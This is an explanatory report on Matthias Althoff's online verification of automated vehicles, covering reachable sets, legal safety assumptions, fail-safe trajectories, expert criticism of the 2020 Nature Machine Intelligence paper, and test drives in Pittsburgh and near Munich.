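# Matthias Althoff's online verification of automated vehicles and the 2020 Nature Machine Intelligence paper

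## What online verification is and what it promises

Online verification is a method for keeping automated vehicles from causing collisions. While the vehicle is driving, software checks each planned manoeuvre and lets the vehicle execute only those it has proved safe. Matthias Althoff, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), has worked on the method since 2007. Two important publications are *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), which Althoff wrote with the roboticist John Dolan of Carnegie Mellon University, and a 2020 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Althoff. This report's account of the 2020 article is based on TUM's announcement, *The accident preventers* (2020), published reactions from other experts, Pek's doctoral thesis and the group's companion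 papers.

### Why testing falls short

The case for checking a vehicle while it drives begins with the number of situations it can meet, which Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (2019). They describe each of ten surrounding road users by four quantities (two coordinates of position, speed and orientation), each of five lanes by three (width, curvature and rate of curvature), and the automated vehicle itself by eight. That makes 63 quantities. If each can take 20 values, there are 20⁶³ situations, or about 10⁸², which is more than the number of atoms in the universe. The figure depends heavily on the choice of 20 values, and many situations would differ only trivially. But even with only two values per quantity, there would still be 2⁶³ situations, about nine billion billion.

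Test drives have a similar problem. Pek and colleagues cite a study estimating that self-driving vehicles would have to cover 440 million kilometres to show, with 95% confidence, that they perform better than human drivers. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving around the clock would need 12.5 years, and its developers would have to start again after each major software change. Even then, they would only have evidence of average performance, and the vehicle could still fail in an untested situation. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, notes that even a residual risk as small as a 0.01% chance of collision per kilometre amounts to one collision every 10,000 kilometres.

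Simulation is cheaper, but each run follows a single possible future. Althoff (2010) explained in his doctoral thesis, *Reachability Analysis and its Application to the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars*, that one run ending in a collision proves a system unsafe, but no number of harmless runs can prove it safe, because they may have missed a dangerous one. Althoff and Dolan add that even testing only the extreme values takes 2 raised to the power *n* + *m* + *o* runs for a system with *n* state variables, *m* inputs and *o* parameters. Their model of a car has seven state variables and 13 uncertain inputs (disturbances and sensor errors), so it would need about a million runs for one manoeuvre. Those runs would still leave out inputs that vary over time, including any that set off a resonance.

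Their alternative is to move the check into the vehicle. A vehicle only has to deal with the situation it is in, rather than 10⁸² situations at once. Engineers can work out some things beforehand, such as time-critical evasive manoeuvres, and store them in a database, but they cannot store a result for every traffic situation. When the check runs on the road, the software has to finish before the vehicle reaches the point where the new plan would begin.

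### A layer between planner and controller

An automated vehicle has a motion planner, the program that computes how it should move over the next few seconds, and a controller, which turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. The planner's output is the *intended trajectory*. A trajectory is a path together with the time at which the vehicle reaches each point on it. The timing matters at a junction because a path alone would let the vehicle cross arbitrarily slowly while other traffic approaches. The *ego vehicle* is the automated vehicle whose manoeuvres the verification software checks.

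Many planners assume that other road users will do the most likely thing, such as keep the same speed. Their plans are safe only as long as those predictions hold. Pek and colleagues therefore insert a safety layer between the planner and the controller. The layer receives the planned trajectories and detected obstacles, and forwards only verified trajectories to the controller. When a new plan fails the check, the automated vehicle keeps following the last plan that passed, which ends with a *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency motion to a safe state.

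Because the verification layer checks plans however the planner produced them, manufacturers can update the planner, or replace it with a machine-learning system, without changing the safety argument. Pek and colleagues conclude that the planner would need no certification under ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Certification would instead focus on the layer, the sensors that supply its data and the controller, whose tracking errors the layer has to bound. Pek and colleagues add that prototypes of the layer's modules have only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for companies to prove the code correct against its specification with existing tools.

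### Reachable sets and the basic test

The check relies on reachability analysis, which computes a system's *reachable set* instead of sampling some of its possible behaviors. This set contains every state the system can reach from its possible starting states under any permitted inputs and disturbances.

Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is travelling at 50 km/h on a straight road and can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², the limit that Pek and colleagues set for other vehicles in their examples. One second from now, its front bumper will be between about 10 metres further on, if the driver brakes fully, and about 18 metres further on, if the driver accelerates fully. Its speed will be between about 21 and 79 km/h. The car's reachable set at that moment is the set of all combinations of position and speed that it can have. Its *occupancy* is the area of road that it could cover at that moment.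 Allowing for the car's length, this area extends from a little over 5 metres to about 18 metres ahead of where the front bumper is now.

In symbols, let χ(*t*; *x*₀, *u*) be the state that a system has at time *t* if it starts in state *x*₀ and receives the inputs *u*. The reachable set is then

R(*t*) = { χ(*t*; *x*₀, *u*) : *x*₀ ∈ X₀ and *u*(*s*) ∈ U for all *s* from 0 to *t* },

where X₀ contains every possible starting state, U contains every permitted input, and the system must remain within its set of possible states throughout. The uncertainty of a measurement enters through X₀: if the sensors can place the other car only to within half a metre, X₀ contains the whole half metre.

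No ordinary car can accelerate at 8 m/s² when it is already doing 50 km/h, so the stretch in the example is deliberately longer than the true one. Exact reachable sets can be computed only in special cases, so Althoff's method computes an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the exact set and may be larger. It therefore misses no possible behaviour. TUM explains that the simplified models have more freedom of movement than real cars and pedestrians, which makes them easier to calculate with, and that the positions they can reach include all the real ones. Applying this technique to all legal and physically possible motions of the other road users gives a *set-based prediction*.

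The ego vehicle's occupancy also has to be computed, even though its plan is known, because gusts of wind, rough road and sensor errors push it off the intended trajectory, by more than a metre in a hard evasive manoeuvre. Althoff and Dolan reject a fixed safety margin around the vehicle, though it would be simpler, because a margin wide enough for swerving at speed would prevent the vehicle from creeping through a gap between parked cars that it could easily clear. They instead compute the possible deviation for each manoeuvre.

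The basic test compares the two kinds of occupancy. Let O_ego(*t*) be the occupancy of the ego vehicle at time *t*, and O_B(*t*) the combined occupancy of everyone and everything else. A plan that runs until time *t*_h passes if

O_ego(*t*) ∩ O_B(*t*) = ∅ for every *t* from 0 to *t*_h,

which means that the areas never share a point, and if the ego vehicle also stays on the drivable part of the road. For safety after *t*_h, the plan has to end in a state that stays safe, such as a standstill in a suitable place.

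If two over-approximations stay apart, the real vehicles stay apart too. An overlap may lie entirely in the extra area added by the over-approximation, however, so the software will reject some safe plans. The predicted areas also grow quickly. After two seconds, the front bumper of the car in the example could be anywhere between 12 and 44 metres further on. Over a long horizon, the areas can fill the whole road and leave the ego vehicle nowhere to go, so the software looks only a short time ahead, three to six seconds according to TUM.

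### Legal safety

Althoff and Dolan aim for *legal safety*, meaning that the ego vehicle never causes a collision, provided that other road users obey the traffic rules in the model. No check of this kind can guarantee that the ego vehicle will never be in a collision. They give the example of a car stuck in a traffic jam, which has nowhere to go if the driver behind is about to run into it.

They took the term "legal safety" from a 2013 journal article by Vanholme, Gruyer and colleagues, *Highly Automated Driving on Highways Based on Legal Safety*, which proposed designing driving systems around traffic rules so that automated vehicles could share the road with human drivers without changes to other vehicles or the infrastructure. The French group had also used the term in *A legal safety concept for highly automated driving on highways* (2011). In a 2012 dissertation with the same title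 as the journal article, Vanholme drew the rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and argued for relying on them because pedestrians and cyclists will never all carry devices that transmit their intentions.

Vanholme's system also had to cope with people who break the rules. It would drive defensively, avoid accidents where possible and otherwise brake hard to reduce the impact. Vanholme left open the ethical question of whether society should accept the accidents that remain. Althoff and his co-authors kept the principle and turned it into a property that software can prove for each manoeuvre. Pek defines a motion plan as safe if it is provably collision-free for any legal behaviour of the other road users.

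The guarantee covers only collisions that the ego vehicle would cause, and it holds only if certain assumptions are true. Popular accounts have sometimes made broader claims. *Looking into the Future* (2022), in TUM's research magazine *Faszination Forschung*, described the aim as making autonomous vehicles "up to 100 % safe".

### The four assumptions

Althoff and Dolan state four:

1. The vehicle's sensors detect every road user who is relevant to the check. The measurements may be inexact, as long as the engineers specify by how much.
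2. The models of the ego vehicle and of other road users enclose all the real behaviour that bears on whether the ego vehicle causes a crash. Sensor noise and disturbances may vary over time in any way at all within their bounds.
3. Those bounds are wide enough to contain every value that occurs, or they contain it with a stated probability, such as 99.999%. If the engineers choose a probability, the guarantee of safety is itself only probabilistic.
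4. Other road users respect the traffic rules until the ego vehicle detects a violation. From then on the software no longer applies the broken rule to that road user.

If a pedestrian starts to cross where there is no crosswalk, the software stops assuming that the person will stay on pavements and crosswalks, and predicts a larger area that they could occupy. Likewise, when a car ahead switches on its reversing lights to park, the software drops the rule that cars do not drive backwards in a lane.

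Engineers can test sensors, models and bounds before a vehicle goes on the road, though not exhaustively, but they cannot test whether a particular pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. The provision for rule-breakers only partly solves this problem, because the software widens its prediction only after it detects a violation. If a pedestrian steps out immediately in front of the car, the last verified plan may not have accounted for it.

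### From crash probabilities to proofs

Althoff's early work offered no guarantees. In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars using Verification Techniques*, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2007) already applied verification online, but the result was the probability of a crash within a given time. They modeled the motion of the vehicles with Markov chains, in which a system jumps between a finite number of states with given probabilities.

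In his 2010 thesis, Althoff computed crash probabilities for roads shared with human drivers instead of classifying situations as safe or unsafe. He explained that when two cars pass each other on a straight road, either could physically swerve into the other, so their reachable sets overlap and a strict check would classify this everyday encounter as unsafe. Althoff concluded that deterministic verification suited only traffic in which every vehicle is automated and broadcasts its plans.

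Legal safety removes this obstacle. If the model excludes the oncoming car crossing into the opposing lane, the car's predicted occupancy stays on its own side, the two sets no longer overlap, and the plan can pass. The verdict then depends on the oncoming driver obeying the rule, which is the fourth assumption.

The change came during and after Althoff's time at Carnegie Mellon, where he was a postdoctoral researcher under Bruce Krogh and John Dolan from March 2010 to March 2012, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. In *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2011), Althoff and Dolan computed, faster than real time, every motion the ego vehicle might make while following a plan under disturbances and sensor noise. In their 2014 paper, they added the occupancy of other road users, sketched how the planner and the check work together,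 and ran the method on the road in a Cadillac.

Althoff returned to TUM as a professor in 2013, after a period at the Technical University of Ilmenau. Pek began doctoral work at TUM and the carmaker BMW in 2015. According to Pek, some online methods still required the vehicle to use a dedicated controller. Others left the vehicle without a safe plan when they rejected the intended one, or lost their guarantee if the designers had failed to implement certain rules. The Munich group published parts of a solution separately, including Koschi's set-based prediction of pedestrians and Pek's methods for planning fail-safe trajectories, both in 2018. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020, presented the combined approach. BMW, the German Research Foundation and a project of the German economics ministry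 helped fund the research, and BMW also provided Pek's doctoral position.

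## How the proof of safety works and what it assumes

The basic test compares the area the ego vehicle could cover with the area all other road users could cover. The proof therefore starts with how the software computes these areas, first for the other road users.

### Predicting other road users

Althoff and Dolan treat another road user as a point that can accelerate in any direction, subject to five constraints:

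- **C1:** It stops accelerating forwards once it reaches a maximum speed, which engineers can set somewhat above the speed limit.
- **C2:** It does not drive backwards in a lane.
- **C3:** Above a certain speed, its forward acceleration falls in inverse proportion to its speed, because its engine has limited power.
- **C4:** Its total acceleration, in whatever direction, never exceeds a fixed maximum.
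- **C5:** It does not leave its road, lane, pavement or crosswalk, though it may change between lanes that run in the same direction.

C3 and C4 come from physics, and the others come from the Vienna Convention. Traffic law contains many more rules, but leaving one out only makes the predicted area larger. The proof still holds, and the ego vehicle drives more cautiously than it needs to.

C4 alone gives a usable prediction. A car that keeps a constant speed *v* is *v·t* further ahead after *t* seconds. If it can accelerate by at most *a* in any direction, it can end up at most ½·*a·t*² away from that point. All the positions it can reach at time *t* therefore lie in a circle of radius ½·*a·t*² centred *v·t* ahead. For a car at 20 m/s that can accelerate or brake at 10 m/s², the circle after one second is centred 20 metres ahead and has a radius of 5 metres. After two seconds, the centre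 is 40 metres ahead and the radius is 20 metres. The car's size must be added to the circle to cover all the space the car could occupy.

The check also has to cover the moments in between, so Althoff and Dolan derived the curve that encloses all the circles as they move and grow. Its points lie

*b*ₓ(*t*) = *v·t* − *a*²*t*³/(2*v*) ahead and *b*ᵧ(*t*) = √(¼*a*²*t*⁴ − (*a*²*t*³/(2*v*))²) to either side.

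In the example, the curve for *t* = 1 passes 17.5 metres ahead and 4.3 metres to either side.

After two seconds the circle is 40 metres wide, enough to cover both pavements and the oncoming lane. A second model therefore handles movement along the lane. It allows for the car being anywhere across the lane's width and applies C1 to C4 to its motion along the lane. Full acceleration from the foremost possible position and highest possible speed gives the front limit, and full braking gives the rear one. For example, if C1 caps the car's speed at 24 m/s, the car can be no more than 48 metres ahead after two seconds, whereas the circle reaches 60 metres. C5 then removes any area beyond the lane or road boundary.

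The software keeps only the area where the simpler models' reachable sets overlap. This area includes every place that a road user who obeys the constraints can reach, because each model allows all of that road user's possible motions, plus some impossible ones. In symbols, if R₀ is the exact reachable set and R₁ to R*ₘ* are the sets from the simpler models, then R₀ ⊆ R*ᵢ* for every *i* implies R₀ ⊆ R₁ ∩ … ∩ R*ₘ*.

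Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, added further constraints, including right of way, the turning circle of vehicles and the duty to leave a safe distance when merging in front of the ego vehicle. By default they let cars brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s² and exceed the speed limit by 20%, and they let pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s. To apply the safe-distance rule, the software subtracts an area from the prediction. This area must be underestimated rather than overestimated, because subtracting too much would exclude legal behaviour by another driver.

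Intersecting models slows the growth of the predicted area but does not stop it. The circle's radius grows with the square of time, so looking twice as far ahead makes the radius four times as large. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) point out in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* that the software must look further ahead if the ego vehicle is to stop more gently. In their simulations the ego vehicle drives at 9 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 2.25 seconds to stop. They allow other vehicles to accelerate at up to 10 m/s², so the circle's radius reaches about 25 metres in that time. Braking half as hard would take 4.5 seconds, and the radius would be about 100 metres. An emergency plan that is comfortable for passengers is therefore more likely to run into a predicted area and fail the check.

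### Bounding the ego vehicle's own motion

For the ego vehicle, the software has the plan and the controller, and must compute how far the vehicle can stray from the plan. Althoff and Dolan use a "bicycle model", which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and they add the equations of the steering and speed controller. The combined equations are nonlinear, and reachable sets take much more computation for nonlinear systems than for linear ones.

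The software therefore divides the manoeuvre into steps of a hundredth of a second and replaces the equations in each step with a linear approximation. To keep the result an over-approximation, it adds the largest possible approximation error as an extra disturbance. However, the size of this error depends on which states the vehicle can reach, and those states in turn depend on the error.

Althoff and Dolan break this circle by guessing the error bound. The software takes the bound from the previous step and enlarges it by a fixed factor, 1.8 in their experiments. It computes the reachable set with this guess and then works out how large the error could be anywhere in that set. If the result lies within the guess, the guess was valid, because the vehicle could leave the computed set only if the error first exceeded the guess, which cannot happen inside the set. If the result is larger than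 the guess, the software stops and rejects the plan as unsafe. It could try again with a larger guess, but then the length of the check would be unpredictable, and the check has to finish before the new plan begins. A bad guess can therefore make the software reject a safe plan, but it cannot make an unsafe plan pass.

The result is only as reliable as the bounds on noise and disturbances it assumes. For position and heading, Althoff and Dolan used an interval of three standard deviations around the measured value, based on the manufacturer's figures. This interval contains 99.7% of normally distributed errors, well short of the 99.999% they give as an example of a probability bound. They left it to future work to validate the disturbance bounds through extensive test drives.

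### Fail-safe trajectories

A plan can avoid every predicted occupancy until its last moment and still leave the vehicle in a state where a collision is unavoidable. For example, a car doing 50 km/h five metres behind a stationary lorry has not yet hit it but can no longer avoid doing so. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore distinguish collision-free states from the *invariably safe set*, the states from which the ego vehicle can remain collision-free for unlimited time.

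The *time-to-react* is the last moment at which the intended trajectory is still inside this set. Until then, the vehicle can follow that trajectory and still have a guaranteed safe manoeuvre available. The software keeps the intended trajectory up to that moment, discards the rest and attaches a fail-safe trajectory, which avoids all predicted occupancies and ends in the invariably safe set. Designers usually want a safety system to interfere as late as possible, so Pek and Althoff start the emergency manoeuvre at the time-to-react.

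Computing the whole invariably safe set would take too long in traffic, so they compute a part of it. (Here the error has to go the other way from the predictions: a set of safe states may be too small but never too large.) One part consists of the states in which the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead:

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) − *v*_b²/(2*a*_b) + *v·δ*

The first term is the ego vehicle's braking distance at speed *v* and deceleration *a*. The second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, and the third is how far the ego vehicle travels during the delay *δ* before its brakes act. This form holds if the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle. Otherwise the two vehicles may come closest while both are still moving, and a longer formula can apply.

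In Pek and Althoff's driving experiments, the ego vehicle can brake at 4 m/s², other vehicles can brake at 5 m/s², and the delay is 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the safe distance is 24.2 − 19.3 + 4.2, or about 9 metres. With Koschi and Althoff's default of 8 m/s² for the car ahead, it is about 16 metres. An ego vehicle following at 10 metres would pass the check under the 5 m/s² limit, but would hit the car ahead if that car then braked at 8 m/s². The mathematics is correct in both cases, but the guarantee depends on the limit the engineers chose.

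The other part of the set contains states from which the ego vehicle can still swerve into a neighbouring lane. With the same experimental values, moving 3.5 metres sideways takes about 1.2 seconds, during which the ego vehicle gains only about 4 metres on the braking car. Swerving can therefore start later than braking if the other lane has room. Pek and Althoff's planner tries braking first and swerves only if braking is not enough. It plans the lengthwise and sideways motion separately, which is fast but can miss some escapes.

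The planner does not bound how far the vehicle strays from its plan. Pek and Althoff suggest either enlarging the obstacles by a safety margin or computing the ego vehicle's reachable set as in 2014, but they do not discuss this further.

### Why a safe vehicle stays safe

A proof by induction extends the result for one plan to the whole journey. The vehicle starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. If the first plan passes the check, the vehicle may set off; otherwise it stays where it is.

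Suppose the vehicle is following a verified plan, which by construction ends with a fail-safe trajectory, and the planner proposes a new plan. If the new plan passes in time, the vehicle switches to it. If it fails, or if the software finds no fail-safe trajectory for it, the vehicle continues with the old plan, which is still valid. Either way, the vehicle has a verified plan with a fail-safe ending for the next round, and by the same reasoning for every round after that. A rejection does not necessarily lead to an emergency stop, because the vehicle may find a new plan before the old one reaches its fail-safe part. Even after braking has begun, the vehicle can return to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes.

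This argument depends mostly on its second case. The old plan is still valid only if the prediction the software checked it against still holds.

### Road users who break the rules

Several experts criticised this premise when the *Nature Machine Intelligence* article appeared in 2020. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, objected that a system based on how people actually behave might prevent collisions that this one would not. He added that victims' families would take little comfort from hearing that the automated vehicle had not strictly caused the crash. John McDermid, who directed a programme on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, agreed that vehicles should avoid accidents even when others are at fault, and doubted that the public would accept "I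 stuck to my trajectory, it was his fault".

Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, explains why the group nevertheless predicts legal behaviour. This is a middle ground between predicting everything physically possible, which would rule out passing oncoming cars, and predicting only the most likely behaviour. Courts also use traffic rules to decide who is responsible. Koschi adds that engineers should be able to adjust the rules to account for common habits such as slight speeding.

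The group also replies that the software stops assuming a road user will follow a rule once it detects that road user breaking it. If the rule is a numerical limit, Koschi and Althoff's version replaces the limit with the measured value plus a margin, so a car measured braking at 9 m/s² gets a new limit of 9.5 m/s². Althoff and Dolan demonstrated this with a virtual oncoming vehicle that left its lane. Once the software dropped the lane rule, the area it predicted the oncoming vehicle could occupy spread across much of the ego vehicle's lane, and the ego vehicle verified a plan to stop before the oncoming vehicle could reach it.

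That worked because there was enough time. At close range the old plan may no longer be safe, in which case the induction guarantees nothing just when a guarantee would be most useful. When a collision has become inevitable, Koschi and Althoff propose switching to a mode that reduces the harm.

In Koschi and Althoff's own test drives, the software had to raise the acceleration limit for only 0.03% of motor vehicles, in one case to 15.14 m/s². But it raised the speed limit for 5.8% of pedestrians and dropped the road-boundary rule for 31% of cyclists. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these cases to imprecise measurements or an incomplete map, for instance where the map had no lane for a cyclist. If so, the percentages overstate how often people break the rules and mostly reflect how often the software has wrong information about the road.

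Engineers can also relax a rule in advance, for example by predicting that pedestrians may step off the kerb anywhere. This protects more people but enlarges the predicted areas, so more plans fail. Chrisley asked whether the software should relax the rule only near registered schools or wherever there are children, whom it may not be able to recognise. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, raised the same difficulty about a pedestrian looking at a phone. The proof cannot settle such questions because the rules are among its assumptions.

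Chrisley also objected that, as he understood the article, the ego vehicle may only follow legal trajectories, so it could not commit a harmless infraction to prevent a multiple collision. Dropping rules for other people does not address this objection. The check also does not cover collisions between other drivers that the ego vehicle's manoeuvres might cause.

### What the sensors miss

The vehicle cannot detect people and vehicles behind a building or a parked van, but the software can allow for them. Orzechowski and colleagues, working in Karlsruhe, find the places where a lane crosses the edge of what the sensors can see. At each relevant place they put a virtual vehicle that could have any speed from zero to 10% above the limit, and predict its occupancy as they would for a real vehicle. They simulated a junction where a container hides the main road. Without virtual vehicles, the ego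 vehicle detected an approaching car too late to be sure of avoiding it, but with them it slowed down beforehand and stopped to give way. Koschi and Althoff extended the idea to hidden pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles.

These virtual road users represent what lies outside the field of view. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area in which the sensors are guaranteed to detect everyone, and Orzechowski and colleagues assumed perfect perception in their simulations. McDermid objected that sensors can make errors inside that area. They can misclassify an object, as in the crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, or mistake two vehicles for one, in which case the software predicts one correctly and the other not at all. He also expected manufacturers to save money by giving the planner and the checker the same sensors. If those sensors miss a pedestrian, the planner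 steers towards the pedestrian and the checker approves the plan.

None of the replies deals with this. Wider error bounds help when the vehicle has detected an object but its exact position is uncertain, but not when the vehicle has missed the object or misidentified it. A separate set of sensors for the checker would make a shared failure less likely, but the proof would still assume that one of the sets works.

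Other groups face the same problem. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review methods that prepare vehicles for events such as sensor failures and sudden cut-ins. They describe a "verification gap" in which researchers can guarantee that a vehicle respects physical constraints if its estimation errors stay within known bounds, but have no equivalent guarantee that it interprets a complex scene correctly. Existing methods for verifying neural networks mostly cover limited disturbances of an image, such as bounded pixel noise.

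### Whether stopping is safe

The proof by induction starts with the vehicle at a standstill, and many fail-safe trajectories end with it stopped. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist at Swansea University, told the Science Media Centre that stationary cars are clearly not always safe, for instance on British motorways.

The method treats a standstill as safe only in certain places. Althoff and Dolan require the vehicle to stop at a safe location, and Pek and Althoff give standstill "in dedicated areas" as an example of a safe state. Orzechowski and colleagues note that when a vehicle merges into or crosses other traffic, a full stop is not a safe state, and the vehicle has to secure a large enough gap instead. Someone therefore has to specify the places where stopping is safe, and the map has to include them.

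Traffic from behind is harder to deal with. When Pek and Althoff plan a fail-safe trajectory in the ego vehicle's current lane, they leave out the vehicles following it, because the law obliges those drivers to keep their distance. An abrupt stop can therefore be safe in the legal sense and still end in a rear-end collision. Zheng and colleagues credit Pek and Althoff with ensuring that a safe continuation always exists without computing the full invariably safe set, but they warn of a similar problem with fail-safe planning in general. If others do not behave as modelled, the fail-safe manoeuvre "itself might provoke a collision".

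### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and other approaches

The best-known comparable proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. As Koschi describes it, RSS sets safe distances lengthwise and sideways and prescribes a proper response, such as braking, when another road user comes closer. Like legal safety, it aims to ensure that the automated vehicle is not to blame for a collision.

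Pek and Althoff argue that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it relies on other road users following common-sense rules, which they may not do. They also say it lacks a formal specification, so it is hard to verify a trajectory while the vehicle is driving. McDermid was more favourable. He called it sensible not to hold a vehicle accountable for accidents that are others' responsibility, such as when someone drives through a red light, and he approved of safety checks at run time. His complaint that road users break the rules applied to both approaches.

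Pek and Althoff's first criticism also applies to their own method, since legal safety fails too when others misbehave. The second is stronger, though Mobileye's researchers called RSS a formal model in the title of their 2017 paper. The Munich method's assumptions are explicit limits that an authority can inspect and change, and the method checks the whole planned motion against everything those limits permit. In principle, RSS and the Munich method could work together. Koschi and Althoff regard their specification as in line with RSS, because RSS describes acceptable behaviour for the automated vehicle and their specification describes it for everyone else.

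Zheng and colleagues contrast fail-safe methods with planners that prepare for several possible futures. Such a planner might keep to one course while it is unclear whether another driver will yield, with a continuation ready for each outcome. This can make driving smoother and less cautious, but it protects only against the outcomes the designers included. Zheng and colleagues expect future vehicles to combine the two, with the planner choosing the course and a fast safety filter intervening when necessary.

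## Test drives and a driving-simulator study

The proof is about a model of the car and the road. Test drives can show whether an on-board computer finishes the check in time and whether a real car can follow the manoeuvres that pass the check.

### The Cadillac in Pittsburgh

Althoff and Dolan ran their tests at Robot City, a former steelworks in Pittsburgh, with a Cadillac SRX that Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute had converted to drive itself. The car succeeded Boss, which won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge race for driverless cars. On each lap of a closed circuit, the car twice moved into the neighbouring lane and back at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), once over potholes and loose tarmac and once on better road. It made 14 runs on the damaged stretch and 13 on the better one.

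A laptop in the car took 4.2 seconds to check a manoeuvre lasting 7.5 seconds. That is fast enough for routine driving, where the car can check a new plan a few seconds before starting it. But if a child steps into the street, the result has to be ready within about 0.1 seconds, and the program was roughly 40 times too slow for that. Nearly all the time went into computing the ego vehicle's reachable set. Predicting the other vehicles took only a few hundredths of a second.

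The obstacles and other traffic were virtual, because any failure with real ones could have caused a crash. In the simulated scene, a stationary obstacle blocks the ego vehicle's lane, so the ego vehicle has to pass it in the oncoming lane, where a car is approaching. The speed limit is 7 m/s, and the software allows for drivers going 20% over it, at 8.4 m/s.

The plan passes when the oncoming car starts 110 to 120 metres away, because the predicted areas never touch, but it fails when the car starts 85 to 95 metres away. The two vehicles approach each other at up to 15.9 m/s, so by a rough calculation a gap of 110 metres closes in about 6.9 seconds and a gap of 85 metres in about 5.3. With the shorter gap, the ego vehicle cannot be sure of returning to its own lane in time, so it keeps to its earlier verified plan and stops behind the obstacle until the road is clear.

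The third scenario begins like the first, but the oncoming car breaks the lane rule. The software detects the violation after 5.9 seconds and verifies a plan to stop. The other car may still hit the stationary ego vehicle.

The Cadillac never made these stops. The researchers could control its speed only through the built-in cruise control, which they could not model, so they kept the speed constant in every run.

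Althoff and Dolan's bounds on disturbances were also provisional. Of the seven disturbances in the model, they set five to zero and allowed only for those in the car's sideways slip and rotation, which damaged tarmac affects most directly. They took the range of starting states partly from recordings of the same runs. Even at this one site, the recordings from the two stretches of road formed two distinct groups, and they expected more variation in other places and weather. They proposed widening a bound whenever a test drive produced a disturbance outside it, but 27 runs of one manoeuvre at one speed are far too few for this method.

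### The BMW near Munich

Pek and Althoff tested the later version of the method, which uses fail-safe trajectories, in 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. According to Pek's thesis, the experiments took place on 13 and 14 August 2018 at a fenced BMW site near Maisach, in weather ranging from heavy rain to sunshine. The road had two lanes and a shoulder, and the speed limit was 15 m/s (54 km/h). The stationary obstacles were foam dummies, which the car detected with its own sensors. The researchers simulated all moving traffic and added it to the car's digital model of its surroundings.

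To show that the safety layer works with any planner, the researchers wrote a deliberately bad one. It chose random target speeds, weaved from side to side and shifted the point at which the car had to stop by a random distance. In one run, it accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to it. The safety layer let the car follow this plan for seven seconds, until the time-to-react, and then stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In a run at 13 m/s, the safety layer steered the car into the left lane instead.

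In another experiment, a simulated car cut in from the left lane and braked hard. It started 45 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which was travelling at 12.6 m/s. The ego vehicle swerved onto the shoulder. In a similar run, the researchers did not let the software use the shoulder, and the ego vehicle braked instead. Where the shoulder was available, swerving could begin a quarter of a second later than braking.

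For the pedestrian experiments, the researchers placed a foam figure at the right-hand edge of the lane. The sensors detected it, and the software treated it as a person walking into the road at 1.5 m/s. In one run, this imaginary pedestrian kept walking, and the car swerved into the left lane at 12.2 m/s before stopping. Pek and Althoff had timed the pedestrian's first step to coincide with the time-to-react, to force a swerve. This timing also ensured that the car had a way to escape, which it might not have if a real pedestrian stepped out later. The car passed in front of the pedestrian, so its safety depended on how fast the pedestrian could move. The settings allowed an acceleration of at most 0.6 m/s² and a speed of at most 2 m/s, and someone who broke into a run would exceed both.

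Pek gives these figures for six of the runs. The last two columns show how far the car strayed from its fail-safe trajectory.

| Obstacle | Escape | Highest sideways acceleration | Time for the check | Largest error lengthwise | Largest error sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam car | Braking | – | 13 ms | 0.55 m | 0.09 m |
| Foam car | Swerving | 4.4 m/s² | 13 ms | 0.90 m | 0.48 m |
| Simulated car cutting in | Braking | – | 27 ms | 0.61 m | 0.02 m |
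| Simulated car cutting in | Swerving | 4.1 m/s² | 26 ms | 0.83 m | 0.96 m |
| Foam pedestrian, simulated as stopping in the lane | Swerving | 4.2 m/s² | 21 ms | 2.25 m | 0.43 m |
| Foam pedestrian, simulated as crossing | Swerving | 4.8 m/s² | 23 ms | 0.83 m | 0.44 m |

These runs are good evidence that the software can work in real time in a car, and that a car can follow the software's planned escape maneuvers, even abrupt ones. All six checks took well under 0.1 seconds, although the engineers had slowed the processor from 3.2 to 1.2 GHz to save energy and limit heat.

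The runs are much weaker evidence about accidents. Pek and Althoff report that the car remained safe in all 127 experiments, but they chose the situations themselves. Even if these had been a random sample of dangerous situations, 127 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 2.3%. The experiments also hardly tested perception. The researchers fed the simulated traffic directly into the car's model of its surroundings, so the sensors did not have to detect it or measure its speed, and the foam dummies stood on an otherwise empty track.

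### What made the check faster

The BMW's check was roughly 200 times faster than the Cadillac's, mainly because it computed something different. On the Cadillac, Althoff and Dolan's program computed the ego vehicle's reachable set, in seven variables, over about 750 steps of a hundredth of a second. On the BMW, Pek and Althoff's program looked for one escape that avoided the other road users' predicted occupancies, without computing the ego vehicle's reachable set. It used steps of a quarter of a second, so a five-second escape had only 20.

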